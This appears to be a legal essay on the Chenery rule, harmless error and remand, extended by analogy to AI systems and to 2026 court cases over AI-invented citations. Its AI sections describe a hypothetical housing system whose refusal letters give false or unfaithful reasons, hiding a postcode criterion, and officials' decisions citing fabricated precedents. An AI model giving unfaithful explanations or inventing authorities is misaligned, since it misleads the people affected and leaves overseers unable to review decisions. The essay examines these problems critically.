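Murphy thinks the Supreme Court's basic mistake in *Chenery* was to ban late reasons categorically, because relying on one is sometimes sensible. Judges have noticed this and respond by what Murphy calls "cheating", which means they keep repeating the rule while finding ways around it. This makes the law confused, and the confusion discourages people from working out how agencies and courts could make good use of late reasons. Murphy would replace the ban with a rule of reason, under which a court would ask whether accepting a particular late reason makes sense.

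Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge quoted in Murphy's article, had similar doubts. She said that if she relaxed any part of the law on agency reasoning, it would be the ban on new explanations from government lawyers. She pointed out that the excluded explanation "may be a winner", and everyone may know that the agency would gladly adopt it. In a debate described in the Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery*, Professor Merrill objected that the rule leads courts to reverse and send back more decisions. Professor Ron Levin defended it as fundamentally sound because it limits the power of agencies.

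The appeal of Murphy's proposal depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to leave choices with the agency, a court can accept a late reason from the agency's head without undermining it. If the aim is to make agencies think carefully before they act, each exception slightly weakens their incentive to do so. If it is political accountability, perhaps the court should refuse the late reason. Murphy's rule of reason would also be harder to apply than a flat ban, under which a judge only has to compare dates. The judge would have to assess whether the new explanation is honest and whether the agency would have acted on it.

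### Questions of law after *Loper Bright*

If *Chenery* protects the agency's power to decide, it should not apply where the agency has no choice. Murphy's later article, *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating*, describes the rule as covering action that the law does not compel and that calls for the agency's judgment.

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. Picking a reading was therefore partly a policy choice, and the agency had to explain it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron*, holding that every statute has a single best reading and that courts must find it for themselves.

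Two years later, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) considered what this means for *Chenery* in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a case about a 2020 air pollution rule. Factories and power plants need a permit for changes that significantly increase their emissions. The rule let operators subtract a project's reductions from its increases at the first step of the test for a significant increase. Environmental groups argued that because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had defended the rule as a policy choice under *Chevron*, the court could not uphold it as the best reading of the statute.

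The court replied that there was "reason to think" *Chenery* no longer applies to pure questions of what a statute means, but did not decide the point. The EPA had also said in 2020 that its rule fitted the best reading of the statute, and the judges were confident it would have adopted the rule on that ground alone. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. Americans for Prosperity Foundation lists two trial courts that noticed the same tension, one of which concluded that *Chenery* does not limit the arguments a court may consider about a statute's meaning.

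The D.C. Circuit's 2026 decision in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* shows the logic more plainly. The tax agency had agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of some taxpayers, and the plaintiffs complained that it had changed its reading of a privacy statute without explaining why. The judges found that the statute clearly allowed the disclosures. They wrote that once a court has settled what a statute means, it has no reason to ask why the agency changed its reading. Even the plaintiffs agreed that if the court read the statute that way, sending the case back for an explanation would be a "useless formality". The court had other grounds for ruling against them, so these remarks may carry less weight in later cases.

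People who challenge an agency do not always benefit when judges decide the legal question themselves instead of sending it back. Notice & Comment describes a trucking company that disputed whether its premises counted as a "mine" under a safety law. The D.C. Circuit at first sent the matter back because the government had not explained its interpretation well enough. The company appealed anyway, and the Supreme Court told the lower court to reconsider in light of *Loper Bright*. The judges then interpreted the law themselves and ruled 2–1 that it covered the premises. The challenger did benefit in *Vasquez-Calix v. Blanche*, an immigration case in which the Ninth Circuit canceled a deportation order outright because the judges saw little point in asking the agency to apply law that "obviously leads to only one conclusion".

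Courts therefore judge an agency by its reasons where it has discretion and by its result where there is one right answer. Many cases involve both. In Notice & Comment's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores*, Reed Shaw gives the example of a statute that tells an agency to set "reasonably necessary or appropriate" workplace safety standards. A court can decide what those words allow, but the agency still chooses within that range and must explain its choice. Even an agency that is right about the law may have to choose how to act on it. That was part of the government's problem with DACA, where the department had not considered how people had come to rely on the program.

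### Which arguments carry over to AI

All of these arguments concern public agencies, so applying them to AI systems is an analogy and not existing law.

Suppose a city official with the power to award hardship grants reviews the AI system's refusal, which rested on a deadline that didn't exist. The system has no authority that the official lacks, so the official can discard the false reason, weigh the family's hardship and refuse the grant anyway without taking over anyone else's choice. In this respect the official resembles an appellate court deciding a point of law. But the official must actually weigh the hardship. If the official approves the refusal merely because a good reason for it might exist, nobody with authority has considered the family's hardship.

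An outside auditor who may review grants but not award them is closer to a court reviewing the SEC. The auditor can report that the reason is bad but cannot supply a better one for the city. If the system works for a federal agency, the *Chenery* rule applies to the agency whether a person or a program wrote its explanation, so the agency's lawyers could not defend the refusal in court with an assessment of hardship that nobody had made.

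Stack's argument does not directly apply to a company that uses AI to sort invoices, because the company is not exercising power delegated by Congress. The company may still refuse, as a management choice, to act on outputs that come without reasons. Stack values the rule partly because it assures the public that accountable officials, and not only their lawyers, have adopted the grounds for a decision. When a public agency sends a letter that a program wrote and no official read, the public has no such assurance, even if every word is correct.

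Eidelson's argument also has to be applied to the people who chose an AI system rather than to the system itself. Public disapproval works on presidents because they care about their reputations, and the people who chose the system may also run for office. If the housing system refuses people because of their postcode but its letters mention only income, residents cannot object to the use of postcodes because they do not know about it. The city council needs to answer for the real reason, so an unfaithful explanation does the same damage here as a pretext.

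The argument that requiring reasons improves deliberation depends on whether the stated reason can affect the result. A chain of thought can, but a letter written after the refusal cannot. A duty to explain might still improve how the people involved act, for instance by leading the city to test the system before using it.

Some explanations help an overseer review a decision even if they don't reflect how the system made it, because they tell the overseer what to check. If a refusal letter cites an income of $42,000, an official can confirm from a payslip that the family is over the limit, even if the system refused the family because of its postcode. So when a question has one right answer, a sound reason can support the result without being the reason the system used. This is much less true of a discretionary grant, where there may be no independent answer to check. An overseer who wants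 to know how the system weighed a family's hardship learns little from an explanation that played no part in the weighing.

Under Ping's stricter reading of *Chenery*, even a correct and timely explanation fails if it does not match the model's actual process. The wording of the 1943 opinion gives this some support, since it refers to the grounds on which the agency "acted". But courts normally apply the rule by comparing what the agency said at the time with what it says later. They investigate whether officials privately had other reasons only when there is strong evidence of bad faith. An unfaithful explanation issued with the decision would pass that test, so Ping's requirement is closer to the law on pretext.

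Judges presume that officials mean what they write, and that presumption is harder to justify for an AI system whose explanations are known to diverge from its computations. An agency could answer that the relevant reasons are those of the official who signs the decision, and that the model is like an assistant who prepares a draft. That answer works if the official has thought about the draft. But Ping warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system instead of looking for more information, and expects it to be worst when the system supplies a plausible explanation. Asking the model to reason step by step may not solve the problem. Ping cites research in which doing so raised a model's confidence at each step, which made some methods of detecting its false statements less reliable.

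In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude suggest that courts should look more closely when Congress has left many value judgments to an agency, when AI does substantive work such as drafting a rule, and when the subject affects people's rights or safety. Courts would scrutinize less closely an official's use of AI to summarize documents or find a technical fact, because the official can check the output and still makes the decision.

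Part of their argument rests on doubts about whether AI can weigh evidence and give reasons, and better systems could overcome those doubts. Their point about values depends less on those doubts. One of their examples is a policy on where to house pregnant teenagers who entered the country without their parents. The agency must choose between more and less restrictive shelters, and between quicker and more careful checks on relatives. A system could reason flawlessly about these choices and still lack the authority to decide which aims matter more.

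Orbea and Froude would require more explanation as discretion grows, as courts have begun to do since *Loper Bright*. In the invented city, that would mean close review of the hardship fund and lighter review of the income limit. But a refusal on either ground can leave a family without housing. If that counts as affecting the family's rights, Orbea and Froude would want closer review of the income decisions too.

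## When does a decision survive bad reasons, and what does sending it back achieve?

American courts sometimes uphold an agency decision despite a bad reason. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", also called the harmless error rule, under which a mistake does not undo a decision if it made no difference to the result. This is hard to combine with the *Chenery* rule, which forbids courts to make the agency's choices. To call an error harmless, a court has to form a view about what the agency would have done without it.

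### Errors that make no difference

*Calcutt* recognized an exception for cases where the law requires the result, as it does for the housing applicant who earns too much, because a court then has little reason to send the decision back.

A decision can also survive if the mistake played no part in it. Suppose an agency supports an order with twenty findings of fact and gets one minor finding wrong. Under a 1964 Supreme Court ruling, *Massachusetts Trustees v. United States*, a court can uphold the order if the mistake clearly "had no bearing" on the procedure or the decision.

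When an agency gives two separate reasons and one is bad, the good one can save the decision if it is enough by itself and the court is confident that the agency would have acted on it alone. The D.C. Circuit reasoned this way about the EPA's air pollution rule. This is compatible with *Chenery* because the agency itself gave the good reason when it made the decision. But a court has to be sure that the two reasons are separate. In *Calcutt* they were not, because only a smaller amount of the same kind of harm remained after the appeals court's corrections.

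The Supreme Court went further in *National Labor Relations Board v. Wyman-Gordon Co* (1969). The Board runs elections in which workers choose whether to have a union. In an earlier case, *Excelsior*, it had announced that employers must give it a list of the voters' names and addresses, which it would pass on to the unions. It applied this requirement only to later elections, not to the companies in that case. The Board cited *Excelsior* when it ordered Wyman-Gordon to provide a list. The company refused, and both unions on the ballot lost.

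Four justices thought the general rule announced in *Excelsior* was invalid, because the Board had in effect legislated without the public notice and comment the law requires. They upheld the order anyway, since the Board had the power to give this company the same instruction in the company's own case. Justice Abe Fortas wrote for them that there was not "the slightest uncertainty" about what the Board would do if it decided again. He said that sending the case back would be "an idle and useless formality", and that *Chenery* did not require courts to turn judicial review into "a ping-pong game".

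Three other justices voted for the same result because they thought *Excelsior* was valid. Justice Black, who wrote for them, warned that Fortas's approach would let the Board ignore the procedures that Congress had set. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, taking the stricter view that the case had to go back to the Board because its main reason was invalid.

Fortas was probably right about what the Board would do, but an agency that has made up its mind is predictable whether or not it is right. The income limit is different because the law itself fixes the result. Like the Board, an AI model that refuses everyone from one postcode might give the same answer every time an overseer sends the file back, and that consistency would not be evidence that the refusals were correct.

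### The Supreme Court's unfinished answer

In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court acknowledged that its decisions on this subject were in tension. The case concerned companies that wanted to sell e-cigarette liquids in dessert, candy and fruit flavors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told manufacturers that their marketing plans, meant to deter new smokers, would be "critical" to their applications. It then turned these companies down for lack of scientific evidence and, to save time, did not look at their plans. In the Supreme Court, the FDA did not contest that this was an error, but argued that it was harmless because the agency had later reviewed very similar plans from other manufacturers and turned them down too.

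The Fifth Circuit had rejected that argument. It read *Calcutt* to mean that an error is harmless only if the law required the agency to reach the same result. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a unanimous Court, held that this reading was too strict, because *Massachusetts Trustees* had recognized another exception and there might be more.

But Alito also doubted the FDA's position. The agency relied on *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), under which courts review agency decisions using the same kind of harmless error rule they apply in civil lawsuits. If that meant a court could uphold a flawed decision whenever it found that the agency would have decided the same way, the exception could nullify the *Chenery* rule. Alito preferred Judge Henry Friendly's 1969 formulation, under which a court should generally send a case back even if it sees a strong possibility that the agency will reach the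 same result by a different route. He added that the FDA had cited no case in which the Court had excused a legal error because of what the agency did in later cases.

The Court left the general question open and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider. A post on Notice & Comment praises the Court for setting out the problem clearly, and notes that *Sanders* never cited *Chenery* and *Calcutt* never mentioned harmless error. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) notes that the Court gave the Fifth Circuit little guidance.

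The FDA's evidence was better than a lawyer's guess because it showed what the agency did with similar plans after reading them. But it was weaker than it appeared, because an agency that has already refused many applications without reading the plans has some motive to find that the plans would not have mattered.

An overseer could deliberately produce the same kind of evidence about an AI system. If the housing system refuses a hardship grant, citing a deadline the family had not missed, the overseer can correct the date and run the file again, preferably several times. Repeated refusals would suggest that the deadline made no difference to the decision, but they would not show whether the family should get the grant.

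### The English test

English law starts much closer to judging decisions by their outcomes. Since 2015, section 31(2A) of the *Senior Courts Act 1981* has required the High Court to refuse a remedy if it seems "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been "substantially different" without the official's error. A judge may disregard this rule only for reasons of exceptional public interest, and must certify that such reasons exist.

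Judges have made the test harder to satisfy when an official has discretion. UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026) describes the case of Ms. Hippolyte from St Lucia, whose father came to Britain in 1956. She applied for permanent residence under the Windrush Scheme, which covers certain Commonwealth migrants and their children. She met every condition except continuous residence, because she had made repeated trips to St Lucia since arriving in 2000. The Home Secretary refused her application without considering whether to make an exception.

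The High Court judge held that this was unlawful but denied Hippolyte a remedy because, in his view, the Home Secretary would very probably have refused an exception, since neither she nor her father had suffered a historic injustice. In 2025 the Court of Appeal reversed the refusal of a remedy. It held that there was no evidence of what the Home Secretary would have done, so the judge had in effect made the decision himself. He had also failed to address Hippolyte's main argument, that the residence condition is only a proxy for a person's ties to the country. Jackson notes in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act* that no appeal court had previously overturned a refusal of relief under this section.

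The English and American rules are therefore closer in practice than the statute suggests, but they treat late evidence differently. In the UK Human Rights Blog article, the barrister Matthew Leitch advises officials to support a section 31(2A) argument early, probably with a witness statement. When the Home Secretary offered a witness statement on appeal, the Court of Appeal refused it because she could have filed it in the High Court. The court did not object in principle to evidence written after the decision. An American court would likely treat a statement about what an official would have decided as an after-the-fact justification.

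English judges can rarely replace a decision with their own. The Act allows this only if a court or tribunal made the original decision, the mistake was one of law, and only one decision would have been possible without that mistake.

### Leaving a decision in force while the agency repairs it

When an American court finds an agency's reasons inadequate, it usually cancels the decision and sends it back ("vacates and remands"). This can do harm if the decision was right. In the 1970s a federal appeals court blocked a rule that required cars to protect their occupants automatically, because of a flaw in the specifications for the crash-test dummy. *Evaluating Remand Without Vacatur* (Daugirdas, 2005) cites the car safety agency's estimate that the rule would otherwise have saved thousands of lives by 1987. At a panel discussion recorded in *Administrative Law Symposium* (Pierce, Elliott and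 colleagues, 1989), the law professor Peter Strauss complained that the court had sent back a complex rule over the dummy's neck.

A court can instead remand without vacating, which keeps the decision in force while requiring the agency to repair its reasoning. In *Allied-Signal v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit gave two factors for choosing between these remedies. The first is how serious the deficiencies are, which the court treated as a measure of how doubtful it is that the agency chose correctly. The second is how disruptive it would be to cancel the decision. Under this test, a court can reject the agency's reasons without assuming that its decision was wrong.

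Daugirdas surveyed how the D.C. Circuit used remand without vacatur, which sends a rule back to the agency but leaves it in force, in the decade after *Allied-Signal*. The court typically applied it to rules with inadequate explanations and occasionally to those with procedural flaws. It did not apply it to rules that violated a statute, because the agency could not lawfully adopt those again.

The remedy also removes much of the pressure on the agency, because it can keep enforcing its rule. Daugirdas found that agencies generally responded slowly and occasionally did not respond. She recommends that courts set deadlines where necessary, hear separate arguments about the remedy, and examine more closely whether the agency is likely to adopt the same policy again. Some judges consider the remedy unlawful. Judge Randolph argued in a 1994 dissent that the Administrative Procedure Act requires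 courts to "set aside" arbitrary decisions, which can only mean canceling them. Defenders reply that courts have traditionally had discretion over remedies.

An overseer who lets the refusal in the deadline version stand could likewise require the city to send a corrected letter by a fixed date, since the city might otherwise never send one.

### What agencies do with a second chance

The case for sending decisions back to agencies depends partly on whether the agencies reconsider them or only rewrite the explanation, as Justice Jackson suspected the SEC of doing in 1947. In *To the Chevron Station*, Schuck and Elliott (1990) set out to test the common assumption that a court's ruling changes what an agency does next. They studied how agency decisions fared in the federal appeals courts and what happened after the courts sent them back.

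Elliott reported at the 1989 symposium that agencies made a major change in about 35 to 40 percent of the cases courts sent back, a good deal more than Elliott had expected. The researchers looked for other explanations and found none. Elliott thought the agencies were responding mainly to having to look at the problem again, and less to how demanding the court's review had been.

That result counts against the strong form of Jackson's complaint, because agencies often did more than reword their reasons. But in the other 60 to 65 percent of cases, the challengers won in court but got no major change. They also faced delays. When appeals courts sent cases back in 1984 and 1985, the agency's new proceedings took 17 months on average. Almost two-thirds finished within a year, but one in ten was still pending after nearly five years.

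These figures cover only decisions that reached a court. At the same symposium, the law professor Cass Sunstein argued that the larger effect comes earlier, when officials know that a court may examine their work. A former Environmental Protection Agency employee in the audience gave an example. After a 1972 ruling against the agency, its lawyers could send a badly prepared rule back to the engineers and say that nobody could defend it in court and that they should at least correct the math. Such a correction would not appear in remand statistics. Elliott doubted that these effects were as large as Sunstein believed and said they were very hard to study.

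Elliott and Schuck also planned to compare courts with the EPA's science advisory board, a group of outside scientists. They hypothesized that agencies would respond more seriously to the scientists, who could find calculation mistakes that judges would miss. If they were right, the value of sending a decision back may depend on how well the reviewer understands it.

### Social Security appeals

The numbers are much larger for disability benefits. If the Social Security Administration turns down a claim, the applicant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then go to the agency's Appeals Council, and finally sue in federal court. Federal courts decided 13,587 of these cases in fiscal year 2025, according to Nick Ortiz Law, a disability law firm. The courts sent 65 percent back to the agency and awarded benefits themselves in only 1 percent.

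Courts therefore found fault with, or at least would not uphold, roughly 8,800 refusals in one year, but not all of those people were necessarily entitled to benefits. The firm writes that a remand often leads to approval but gives no rate. The agency's quarterly series, *National New Court Cases and Court Remand Activity FY 2025* (Social Security Administration, 2025), counts remanded cases received, finished and still pending, but not how many claimants won.

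The nearest benchmark is the overall success rate at hearings. *Daily Dose of Data from SSA* (2025), published by NOSSCR, an organization of claimants' representatives, reports that administrative law judges awarded benefits in 51 percent of cases in 2024, up from 45 percent in 2023. If people whose cases came back from court won at the 2024 rate, about 4,500 of the 8,800 would eventually receive benefits. The real rate could be higher, because a court has already questioned the refusal, or lower, because everyone in this group has already lost at least once.

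The rise from 45 to 51 percent is a reason not to read too much into such figures, since approval rates can change by several points in a year without any change in how well judges explain their decisions. Some people who win on a second attempt may do so because their health has worsened or they have found better medical evidence.

### Whether review slows agencies down

Remands take time, and critics say that strict judicial review also makes agencies reluctant to issue major rules at all, an effect they call ossification. Daugirdas summarizes the debate. Some agencies found that even exhaustive records did not protect them in court, and turned to policy statements, manuals and other informal documents that do not require public comment. The best-known evidence is a 1987 case study by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who documented a decline in rulemaking at the federal car safety agency.

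One agency may not be typical, though. Richard Pierce believes that ossification is real but limits the claim to major rules that depend on complicated scientific and factual questions. Agencies still issue hundreds of other rules each year quickly and fairly cheaply. Cary Coglianese wrote in 2002 that the evidence for a general retreat from rulemaking was much less clear than people supposed.

It is also hard to isolate the effect of the courts. The White House budget office reviews major rules before agencies can issue them, and Congress has added its own requirements for analysis. Even at the symposium, Sunstein and Elliott disagreed about what Mashaw and Harfst had found. Elliott thought the study was mainly about politics, with courts playing only a part. It seems safe to say that demanding judicial review slowed some important rules at some agencies, but this evidence does not show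 how large the effect was across the government.

### *Chenery* cheating

Judges have a reason to avoid a remand if it takes more than a year and often ends with much the same decision. That may explain some of what Murphy calls "cheating". According to *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating*, courts do it "with or without acknowledging that they are doing so".

A court does less harm when it makes an exception openly than when it hides one. In *Wyman-Gordon*, Fortas explained why he would not send the case back, so Harlan could answer him. When a judge fills a gap in an agency's explanation and presents the result as the agency's own reasoning, the exception is much harder to challenge. It can be hard to tell whether a judge is describing an agency's reasoning or adding to it, and *Chenery Unmasked* quotes Friendly's remark that applying the rule is "perhaps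 more art than science".

Agencies too can avoid the rule's effects, by writing a new explanation for a decision they never intended to change, making policy through informal documents, or ignoring a remand that left their regulation in force. None of these necessarily breaks the law, but each makes it less likely that someone will reconsider the decision, and getting it reconsidered was much of the purpose of sending it back.

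### How often was the badly reasoned decision also wrong?

It is tempting to read Elliott's 35 to 40 percent as the share of badly reasoned decisions that were wrong. That would be correct if agencies changed every wrong decision after a remand and left every right one alone. Let $p$ be the share of remanded decisions that were wrong, $d$ the chance that an agency changes a wrong decision when it gets it back, and $e$ the chance that it changes a right one. The share of decisions that change is then

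$$c = pd + (1-p)e$$

Suppose $c$ is 37.5 percent, the middle of Elliott's range, and agencies change one right decision in ten, perhaps because a new administration has other priorities. Then $p$ is about 31 percent if they correct every wrong decision, and 55 percent if they correct only 60 percent of them and defend the rest. These values of $d$ and $e$ are invented, and real ones cannot be worked out from the remand figures alone. For many discretionary decisions, $p$ is also unclear, because two different results could both have been reasonable.

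Remanded decisions are also an unrepresentative sample of badly reasoned decisions. Courts try not to send back cases in which the error obviously made no difference, and those are the cases in which the result was most likely to be right. So the share of wrong results is probably lower among all badly reasoned decisions than among remanded ones. Judges who secretly overlooked bad reasons would affect the sample too, since they are most tempted to do so when they agree with the result.

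Even with these problems, a major change in more than a third of cases suggests that a court's criticism of an agency's reasoning was often a useful warning about the decision itself, though far from proof that the decision was wrong. Someone estimating $p$ for an AI system can often get better evidence by testing the system on questions with known answers and checking how often a bad reason comes with a wrong answer.

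## What has the law done when AI supplied false reasons?

In 2026, Indian courts gave opposite answers on whether a decision containing invented material can stand. In January, a state High Court upheld an order that cited nonexistent judgments, because the order applied the law correctly. In July, the Supreme Court ruled that a court must set aside a decision if even an "iota" of invented material entered it, whether or not that material affected the decision.

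### Four judgments that did not exist

The January case began as a property dispute in the state of Andhra Pradesh. The trial court appointed a lawyer to record the property's physical features, and the defendants, Gummadi Usha Rani and another person, objected to the lawyer's report. In August 2025 the trial judge dismissed their objections, citing four earlier judgments that did not exist.

When the High Court asked the trial judge for an explanation, the judge admitted that an AI tool had produced the citations, said they were used in good faith, and promised to be more careful, according to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*. The High Court warned about the harm invented precedents do but let the order stand, since "the law stated in the order and its application is correct". The report at issue in the case was only a piece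 of evidence, and the defendants could still challenge it by cross-examination at trial.

This resembles the rule that an appellate court affirms a right result reached for a wrong reason, but the High Court also examined the reasoning. It found that the trial judge had applied settled principles that real cases supported, even though the cited cases did not exist.

The defendants appealed, and two judges of the Supreme Court of India took a much harsher view. In *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), an interim order of February 27, they wrote that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct. They explained that they were worried about how the trial court had reached its decision rather than the decision itself. They temporarily barred the trial court from relying on the property report and appointed a senior lawyer,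 Shyam Divan, to advise them.

That order did not settle whether the trial judge's ruling was valid. *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026) describes a hearing in May at which the judges asked the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, to set up an expert committee. The judges then postponed the case until May 26. The same two judges were about to answer the general question in a different case, with far more money at stake.

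### "Even if an iota"

In 2013 Jammu and Kashmir Bank lent 2 billion rupees to a utilities company. Another company in the same group, Essel Infraprojects, guaranteed the loan. The borrower defaulted, and in 2023 the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal to begin insolvency proceedings against Essel. Essel had transferred the land that secured the loan to another company in a court-approved reorganization. It argued that the guarantee had gone with the land, so it was no longer the guarantor.

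In *Jammu and Kashmir Bank Limited V/s Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2024), the National Company Law Tribunal sided with the bank. One of Essel's directors, Pooja Ramesh Singh, appealed and lost in September 2025. The appeal tribunal listed six precedents that the first tribunal had relied on and did not notice anything wrong with them. Aggarwal, Desikan and Patel point out in *Non-existent citations, real consequences* that the lawyers on both sides had missed the problem too.

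Singh's lawyer raised the problem in the Supreme Court, and the judges looked up all six citations. Three led to no judgment. Two led to real judgments, but the paragraphs the tribunal quoted from them did not exist. The sixth misnamed a real judgment and quoted another nonexistent paragraph. The bank swore that its lawyers had supplied none of the citations and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

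In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026), the Supreme Court of India canceled both rulings. The judges wrote that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", regardless of whether the material had "a direct or indirect bearing" on it. They compared fake precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, because both are invisible and do their damage before anyone notices. The comparison helps explain why the rule rejects the whole decision, not just the parts that rely on fake precedents.

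This is stricter than anything in the *Chenery* line of cases, where a court can overlook a mistake that clearly did not affect the decision. It is also narrower than it sounds, because the judges were concerned with invented material that a court presents as precedent, and they said expressly that they were not restricting the proper use of AI. In the invented city, their reasoning would apply, at least by analogy, to the letter that cites a nonexistent regulation, but not to the equally false letter about the missed deadline.

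### The same result, 53 days later

The Supreme Court expressed no opinion on whether Essel owed the money. It asked the tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks. The tribunal took 53 days, and on August 24 it again ordered insolvency proceedings against Essel.

This time the National Company Law Tribunal based its reasons mainly on the guarantee itself, in *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited Vs Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026). It quoted a clause under which the guarantee survives any "absorption" or "amalgamation" of Essel with another company. Another clause made the guarantee additional to any other security, so it did not depend on who owned the land. The reorganization had transferred only the debts belonging to the land project, and its terms did not mention the guarantee. In 2017 the bank had also asked the land's new owner for a guarantee. Essel said that this replaced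 its own, but the tribunal found no document releasing Essel.

Someone who values reasons only for the results they lead to will find this outcome frustrating. The appeal tribunal had already cited the amalgamation clause in 2025, so the case contained at least one genuine reason for the result before the Supreme Court canceled that result. The bank also told the tribunal that the tribunal had already ruled, in a related case in January 2026, that the guarantee had not moved to the new owner. An American judge like Abe Fortas, who thought courts should not play ping-pong with agencies, might well have called the remand useless.

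But the clause covers absorption and amalgamation, while the land first left Essel in a demerger, the splitting of one company into two, so the tribunal also needed its further points about the terms of the reorganization. It decided that the bank could hold both companies liable, despite the bank's argument in another proceeding that the new owner had taken Essel's place. Essel can now see why it lost and can challenge each step of the reasoning, which it could not usefully do when the cited authority was imaginary.

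### What a zero-tolerance rule buys, and who pays

Under the Supreme Court's iota rule, a reviewer only has to look up the citations, not work out what the tribunal would have done without the fake precedents. That question is the main difficulty in harmless error cases, and it is especially hard here because a judge who relied on six invented authorities may not know how much they mattered.

The rule also gives the losing party a strong reason to check every citation in the judgment. Courts probably need that help. The judges in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* said it would be hard for a court to verify every case that lawyers cite, and two tribunals and several lawyers had failed to catch the false citations there.

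The bank suffered much of the harm, although by its own account it had done nothing wrong. It had applied for the insolvency in November 2023, and nearly three years later it was back where the tribunal had put it in August 2024. The fake precedents did not cause all of that delay, because Singh would have appealed anyway. The Supreme Court had already frozen the proceedings in September 2025, according to the list of orders kept by IBBI, India's insolvency regulator. The repeat decision alone added 53 days. At the 12.2 percent interest the bank was claiming on about 700 million rupees of principal, that comes to roughly 12 million rupees, which the bank may never recover because the company is insolvent.

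A delay of this kind could do far more harm to someone who needs the money to live on. If a tribunal correctly awards a disability pension but cites four real cases and one invented one, the iota rule, taken literally, cancels the award. The claimant then has to wait for a new decision because of someone else's mistake. The government could also use the rule to postpone a payment it knows it owes.

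A party that expects to lose could also abuse the rule by slipping an invented case into its own written argument and hoping that the judge repeats it. The threat of professional discipline should deter most lawyers, and the Supreme Court told the Bar Council to work out penalties, but people who represent themselves don't face that threat. If the rule is harsh enough, judges may also avoid citing precedents for fear of citing a fake one, which could make their judgments shorter and less informative.

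Most of these burdens depend on when somebody finds the fake. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that courts require a list of citations in a standard format with every filing, so that a simple program can check whether each case exists and whether each quotation appears in it. If the same check ran on a tribunal's draft, rejecting the draft would take a few minutes. The Supreme Court's rule is burdensome mainly because it applied after two tribunals had ruled and the parties had spent years in litigation.

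### From tribunals to a customs officer

In September 2026, two other Supreme Court judges applied the iota rule to a government official. A customs officer in Surat had fined Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya about 4.25 billion rupees for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown. Gadiya argued that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles in the officer's order.

In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs. Union of India & Anr* (2026), the Supreme Court of India checked the citations and found that some were fake, which the government's lawyer did not contest. The judges set the fine aside without considering whether Gadiya had misdescribed the diamonds. They sent the case to a different officer of the same rank and left any discipline to the first officer's superiors.

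Using a new officer partly answers Justice Jackson's complaint about remands, because the new officer has no earlier order to defend. But the customs service as a whole still has an interest in the fine.

*Gadiya* also extends the rule in a way that may cause difficulty. The officer cited some real cases for points they did not establish, and the judges concluded that this too "appears to be a hallucination of AI". People often misread cases as well. The SEC did so in its first *Chenery* order, and courts treat that as an ordinary legal mistake, which they can sometimes excuse. If the same mistake invalidates a decision when AI makes it, a court has to find out whether a person or AI made it, and the misreading seldom shows which. Treating both alike would be simpler. The judges did not have to face this problem because the officer had also cited cases that did not exist.

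Other Indian courts had already dealt with officials' fake citations less drastically. Bar and Bench, a legal news site, reports that the Bombay High Court sent back a tax assessment and ordered the tax officer to give the company a hearing by the end of 2025. The officer had to tell the company at least seven days in advance which judgments the new assessment might rely on. The company could then check them before the decision rather than on appeal.

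The Supreme Court has also published draft regulations on the use of AI in courts, which were not final when it decided *Gadiya*. The judges in that case accepted AI as an aid that speeds up decisions but thought it dangerous to let AI make them.

### Georgia's divorce case

In June 2025, a year before the Indian ruling, the Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed a similar order in *Shahid v. Esaam*. A woman had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, and the court refused in an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. According to the order, her former husband's lawyer had drafted it, a common practice in many American courts. When she pointed out the fake cases on appeal, the lawyer cited more of them in a reply brief.

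The appeal court canceled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. It said the invented precedents prevented meaningful review. This ground is narrower than India's. On this reasoning, fake authorities matter because they leave the reviewing court unable to tell whether the decision was sound, so one fake citation among many real ones might make no difference.

Canceling the order in Georgia took a victory away from the side whose lawyer had apparently written the false reasons, while in India it took one away from a bank that had not supplied them. A reviewer who wanted to deter fake citations without hurting innocent parties could reasonably treat the two situations differently, but the iota rule treats them the same.

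Georgia's Supreme Court also issued an order about invented citations in 2026, in the case of Hannah Payne, who had been convicted of murder. In criminal cases, how much disruption a strict rule causes depends largely on which document contains the fakes. The delay may be short if a judge has to rewrite a ruling on a request for a new trial, but if a court overturns a conviction, witnesses and the victim's family may have to go through a second trial.

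### When the use of AI is only an inference

The trial judge in Andhra Pradesh admitted using AI, but officials often do not disclose it. In August 2026, in *Hennepin County v. HHS*, a judge found that a grants policy of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services was likely arbitrary. The judge also inferred the use of AI from citations that had the marks of it. The policy was also in doubt on its merits, so the case is not an example of a court rejecting a correct decision because of its reasons. The citations were at most further evidence that the department had not thought the policy through.

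It probably should not matter much whether a program or an employee invented a citation, because a study that does not exist gives a policy no support in either case. The origin matters more for predicting other errors, since a program that invented one source may have written other parts of the document too.

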